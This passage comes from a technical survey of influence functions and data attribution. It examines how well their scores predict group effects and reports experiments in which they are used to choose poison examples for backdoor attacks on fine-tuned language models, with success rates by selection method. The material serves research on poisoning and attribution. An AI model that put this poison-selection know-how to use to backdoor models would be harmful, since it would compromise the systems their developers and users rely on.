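Effects can also cancel, so that removing two points changes a prediction less than removing one of them. Hu and colleagues prove that choosing the points with the largest individual effects can miss the most influential pair, even when those effects are computed exactly. Recomputing the scores after each choice takes more computation but partly solves the problem, and it helped in their experiments with neural networks.

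On real data, the sums are often better than these examples suggest. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained penalized logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They chose most groups to have similar members and to change the model a lot when removed. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted effects were often much too small. Koh and colleagues could not fully explain the high correlations. They also constructed artificial groups for which the predicted effect was unrelated to a close approximation of the true one, or had the opposite sign.

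They note that the underestimate becomes an overestimate when someone adds data, as with the copies of 11. A poisoner who adds examples should therefore expect less damage than the scores predict. These models have a single solution and an exact Hessian, so nonconvexity does not explain why the effects fail to add up.

### Selecting poisons for language models

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of influence scores as a tool for choosing poisons. It studies backdoor attacks on the fine-tuning of language models. In its main tests, the attacker has a fixed pool of 800 or 900 candidate examples and may use only a few of them. The model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples stay the same, so only the choice of examples varies. Across three tasks with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending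 on which examples were chosen.

Muhamed and colleagues compared influence scores with a scorer that learns from whole sets. To build the scorer, they fine-tuned the model on hundreds of different sets, measured the results, and trained a small language model to predict them. Every method could also use trial runs to choose the best of its top-ranked sets. The table gives the success rate averaged over the three tasks.

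| How the attacker chose the set | Trial runs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| At random, typical set | 1,500 | 24% |
| Best influence method | 10 | 40% |
| Best influence method | 1,500 | 56% |
| At random, best set found | 1,500 | 56% |
| Scorer trained on whole sets | 1,500 | 77% |

The influence scores were clearly useful with only ten trial runs, but with 1,500 they did no better on average than testing random sets. They did better on one task and worse on the other two.

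Influence functions should work better in this setting because the victim starts from public weights that the attacker also has. The warm-start gap ought therefore to be much smaller than for a network trained from scratch. Muhamed and colleagues name two other sources of error. *Precision loss* is the difference between an example's estimated effect and its true one. *Additivity loss* is the error that remains when every individual estimate is correct but the examples' combined effect differs from the sum of their individual effects.

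Their trials show that the examples interact strongly. On one task, they built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most in trial runs. The success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached 49% together, and four copies of the single best one reached 0%.

Part of this comes from how they measure success. A model either produces the attacker's output or doesn't, so an attack that falls just short is scored the same as one that has no effect. In the example with copies of 11, suppose the attack succeeds only if the mean passes 1.5. One copy then fails and two succeed, although the second copy moves the mean less than the first.

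It is less certain that additivity loss explains most of the gap between 56% and 77%. Muhamed and colleagues also tried other scorers, including a linear regression on the average of the examples' internal features, which in its basic form adds up a contribution from each example. This regression ranked sets about as well as scorers that can represent interactions, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning from real training results. The evidence is limited because some versions of the regression also included similarities between pairs of examples, and the test ranked a few hundred sets instead of searching for the strongest. A cleaner test would score each example by its exact individual effect and measure how well the sums of those scores select sets.

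Searching more candidates for high scores could lower the success rate. On a much smaller model, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates. TRAK selected sets with higher scores, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%, while the learned scorer's rose from 60% to 68%. In another test, they edited the text of one selected example to raise its TRAK score. The edits could roughly double the score, but the success rate stayed between 9% and 13% on two tasks. On the third, it rose from 38% to 69%.

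A larger pool contains more examples whose scores are too high by chance, but random errors of equal size would only reduce the benefit of the extra search. For success to fall, the highest-scoring examples must have unusually large errors or work badly together. The drop could also be partly due to chance, since each figure comes from the best of ten sets.

These experiments provide little evidence about unseen seeds. The main ones used the full dataset at every training step, so the same poison set always gave the same result. With ordinary small batches, success varied from seed to seed, although the learned scorer's sets still did better on average than those chosen by influence. In one check with twice as much clean data, the scorer's sets failed completely under full-batch training but reached up to 71% success for individual seeds with small batches. Muhamed and colleagues also did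 not test whether the poisons lower overall accuracy, which is a broader goal than backdoor success.

### The cost of exact scores

More exact derivatives would reduce precision loss, but MAGIC requires a separate backward pass through training for every prediction. For 1,000 test images, that would take the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the number of passes. It treats the scores as a matrix with one row per test input and one column per training example. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can compute any weighted sum of the rows as easily as a single row. The method computes a limited number of these sums and approximates every row as a combination of them. To find each combination, it runs one additional forward pass per sum, which measures how strongly each row overlaps with that sum.

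The best sums to measure depend on the purpose. Test inputs with large scores should count for more when recovering the matrix itself, but every input should count equally when predicting how retraining would rank different removals. The paper has a version for each purpose, and both outperformed the alternatives on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

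The saving helps someone who wants to trace many predictions separately, such as a developer looking for the source of bad outputs, but an indiscriminate attacker gains little because they need only the average validation loss. The method also cannot combine seeds, because the rows share one training run with all its random choices fixed. It still makes predictions for a group of examples by summing their individual scores, so additivity loss remains.
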